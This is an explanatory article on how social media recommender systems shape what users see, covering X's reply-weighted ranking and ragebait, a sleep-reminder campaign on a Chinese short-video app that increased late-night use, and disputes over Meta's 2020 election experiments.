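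### How good is the evidence for the reply loop?

The study was observational, and its evidence on replies is thin. The data on individual engagement cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, the comparison between Democrats and Republicans depends on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally and with more data.

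Popular accounts have been less careful. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but in the paper most engagement was with posts that matched users' values.

The gap between the parties could also arise without any difference in how people reply. If X's system promoted tradition and security to everyone, the feed would clash more with Democrats' values, provided that Democrats rank these two lower. The study found some evidence for this. Across the whole platform, the posts with the most engagement were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats', and a system that learns from everyone's reactions would pick up that pattern. This would still be a feedback loop, but one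 caused by the makeup of X's audience and not by Democrats' arguments.

The best support for the reply loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study after it appeared in August 2026. In a post quoted by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the "largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that "we were aware" angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to Bier, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends the previous month, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

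Bier gave no data but did describe what people at X knew, which the study couldn't show. The loop may have begun unintentionally, but once staff understood it, they were leaving it in place until they changed the formula. Bier didn't say how long that took. The change was deliberate steering because it was meant to make one kind of post less common. This also makes it more likely that X cut the general weight on replies in August for the same reason, though Bier was describing a separate change.

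### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Deliberate steering can also go wrong because the recommender learns from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes the best-documented case, a sleep campaign that raised late-night use by 14.75 percent. The campaign used reminder clips recorded by 28 celebrities and ran for eight days in the spring of 2022 on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users.

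The platform assigned a random 10 percent of its users to the campaign. When they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder clips. This bonus was plainly a policy term. It stopped once a user had received one clip, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app serves an average user in a day.

The researchers compared 100,000 users in the campaign group with 100,000 outside it. About 18 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second received a reminder. During the campaign, the first group spent 2.2 percent more time on the app overall. Their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. Two checks support the result. Campaign users who never opened the app at night behaved like everyone else, and the time people spent on live streams, which the boost didn't affect, stayed the same.

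The study also estimates that late-night use rose by 93 percent among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. That figure is misleading because it divides the increase by the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. People who were up to see the reminders would normally use the app more at that hour, so their use rose by a smaller proportion.

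Randomisation shows that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. The researchers argue that the boost worked as forced exploration, revealing a taste for celebrity content that the system had missed. As evidence, they found that the mix of videos in people's feeds changed for weeks after the boost ended, and that topics popular with fans of celebrity content gained the most.

These shifts were small, however. Games, which gained more than almost any other topic, went from 3.9 to about 4.1 percent of recommendations. Celebrity videos themselves gained less. Recommendations also depend on the time of day, so people who stayed up later might have received a different mix even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. The theory predicts the largest effect among users who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern,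 but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

Whichever explanation is right, the case shows the risk of inferring a motive from a result. An outsider with perfect data would have seen the platform secretly boost celebrity videos at two in the morning, followed by weeks of heavier use. They would naturally have concluded that the platform wanted to keep people awake. The platform was steering users deliberately, but its stated aim was the opposite.

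### What a control group can't be shielded from

Unlike patients in most drug trials, users of a recommender can affect each other's results, because they share a system that learns from all of them. If the campaign users' behavior led the app to treat a certain celebrity as popular, it may have shown more of that celebrity to the control group too. That would make the two groups look more alike, so the experiment would understate the effect. The researchers think this leakage was small because only one user in ten was in the campaign, but they can't rule it out.

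Creators also adapt to how the feed orders posts. If one user in a thousand gets a chronological feed, creators will keep writing for the ranked one, so that user will still see posts designed to provoke replies. If everyone got a chronological feed, creators would benefit less from such posts and might write fewer of them. An experiment on individual users can't measure this effect, even if the platform runs it perfectly. When a change affects what people post, the experiment's result may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the platform changed everyone's feed.

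### Meta's emergency measures

Randomisation also can't guarantee that the feed being tested is the one users normally see. There is a dispute over whether it was in the largest academic experiments on social media, which Meta and outside researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election.

According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics in the partnership and chose 15 others to join them. Meta said that neither the company nor its researchers could restrict or tamper with the findings, but it was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods.

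In one of the experiments, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the project, which removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, also left attitudes unchanged. Meta has pointed to the research as evidence that its platforms have less political influence than many people assume.

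In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the study hadn't accounted for temporary changes Meta made to the ranked feed after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that there were 63 such measures in 2020 and that the public doesn't know the timing or effects of most of them.

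The measures affected the ranked feed, which the control group kept. According to Bagchi and colleagues, these users therefore saw less misinformation than they would have in ordinary times. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, cites an estimate that the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24 percent.

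A cut of that size could reverse a finding. Suppose untrustworthy posts normally make up 5 percent of the ranked feed and 4.5 percent of the chronological one, so ranking slightly increases exposure to them. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 percent, to 3.8 percent, even a flawlessly randomised experiment run in those weeks would find that ranking protects people from misinformation.

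Much of the study is still valid despite the objection. Users were assigned at random, so the comparison is valid for the feeds they had at the time. The objection also applies more strongly to what people saw than to what they came to believe, because less misinformation in the control group doesn't by itself show that the ordinary feed would have changed anyone's politics. The emergency changes covered only part of the study, and they were how Facebook's recommender worked during a disputed election, a period many people care about. But the result is not a finding about Facebook's ranking in general.

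Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave the ranked feed, and the X experiment suggests that such a test can miss an effect. Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effect when people left X's ranked feed, but they did find an effect on attitudes when people switched to it. Meta's users had been on ranked feeds for years, so any effect of ranking on their views and follow lists may have occurred long before 2020.

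UTS again raises the control-group problem, this time about a newer Meta-backed study that tested further cleanup of feeds while the emergency measures were already in force. The study also counted a source as trustworthy unless Meta's checks had caught it, a measurement problem that randomisation can't solve. UTS cites an estimate that, among posts about COVID vaccines, unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of everything fact-checkers caught.

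In their letter, Bagchi and colleagues warn that companies "could conceivably change their algorithms to improve their public image" during a study, University College Dublin reports. Researchers working with a platform usually register their plans in advance, so the company can know what they will measure, but nothing obliges it to announce changes to its algorithm. The warning matters even if no company has changed its algorithm for this reason, and Meta had an obvious other reason for its measures in the weeks after the election.

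Independent experiments reduce this risk but don't remove it. X didn't run Gauthier and colleagues' study, but it could have altered the ranked feed at any point in the seven weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that they might not have known. A platform that experiments on its own users knows what it changed, but the public may not. TikTok, for example, knew which safeguard its holdout group was missing, while the public learned this from a leaked document.
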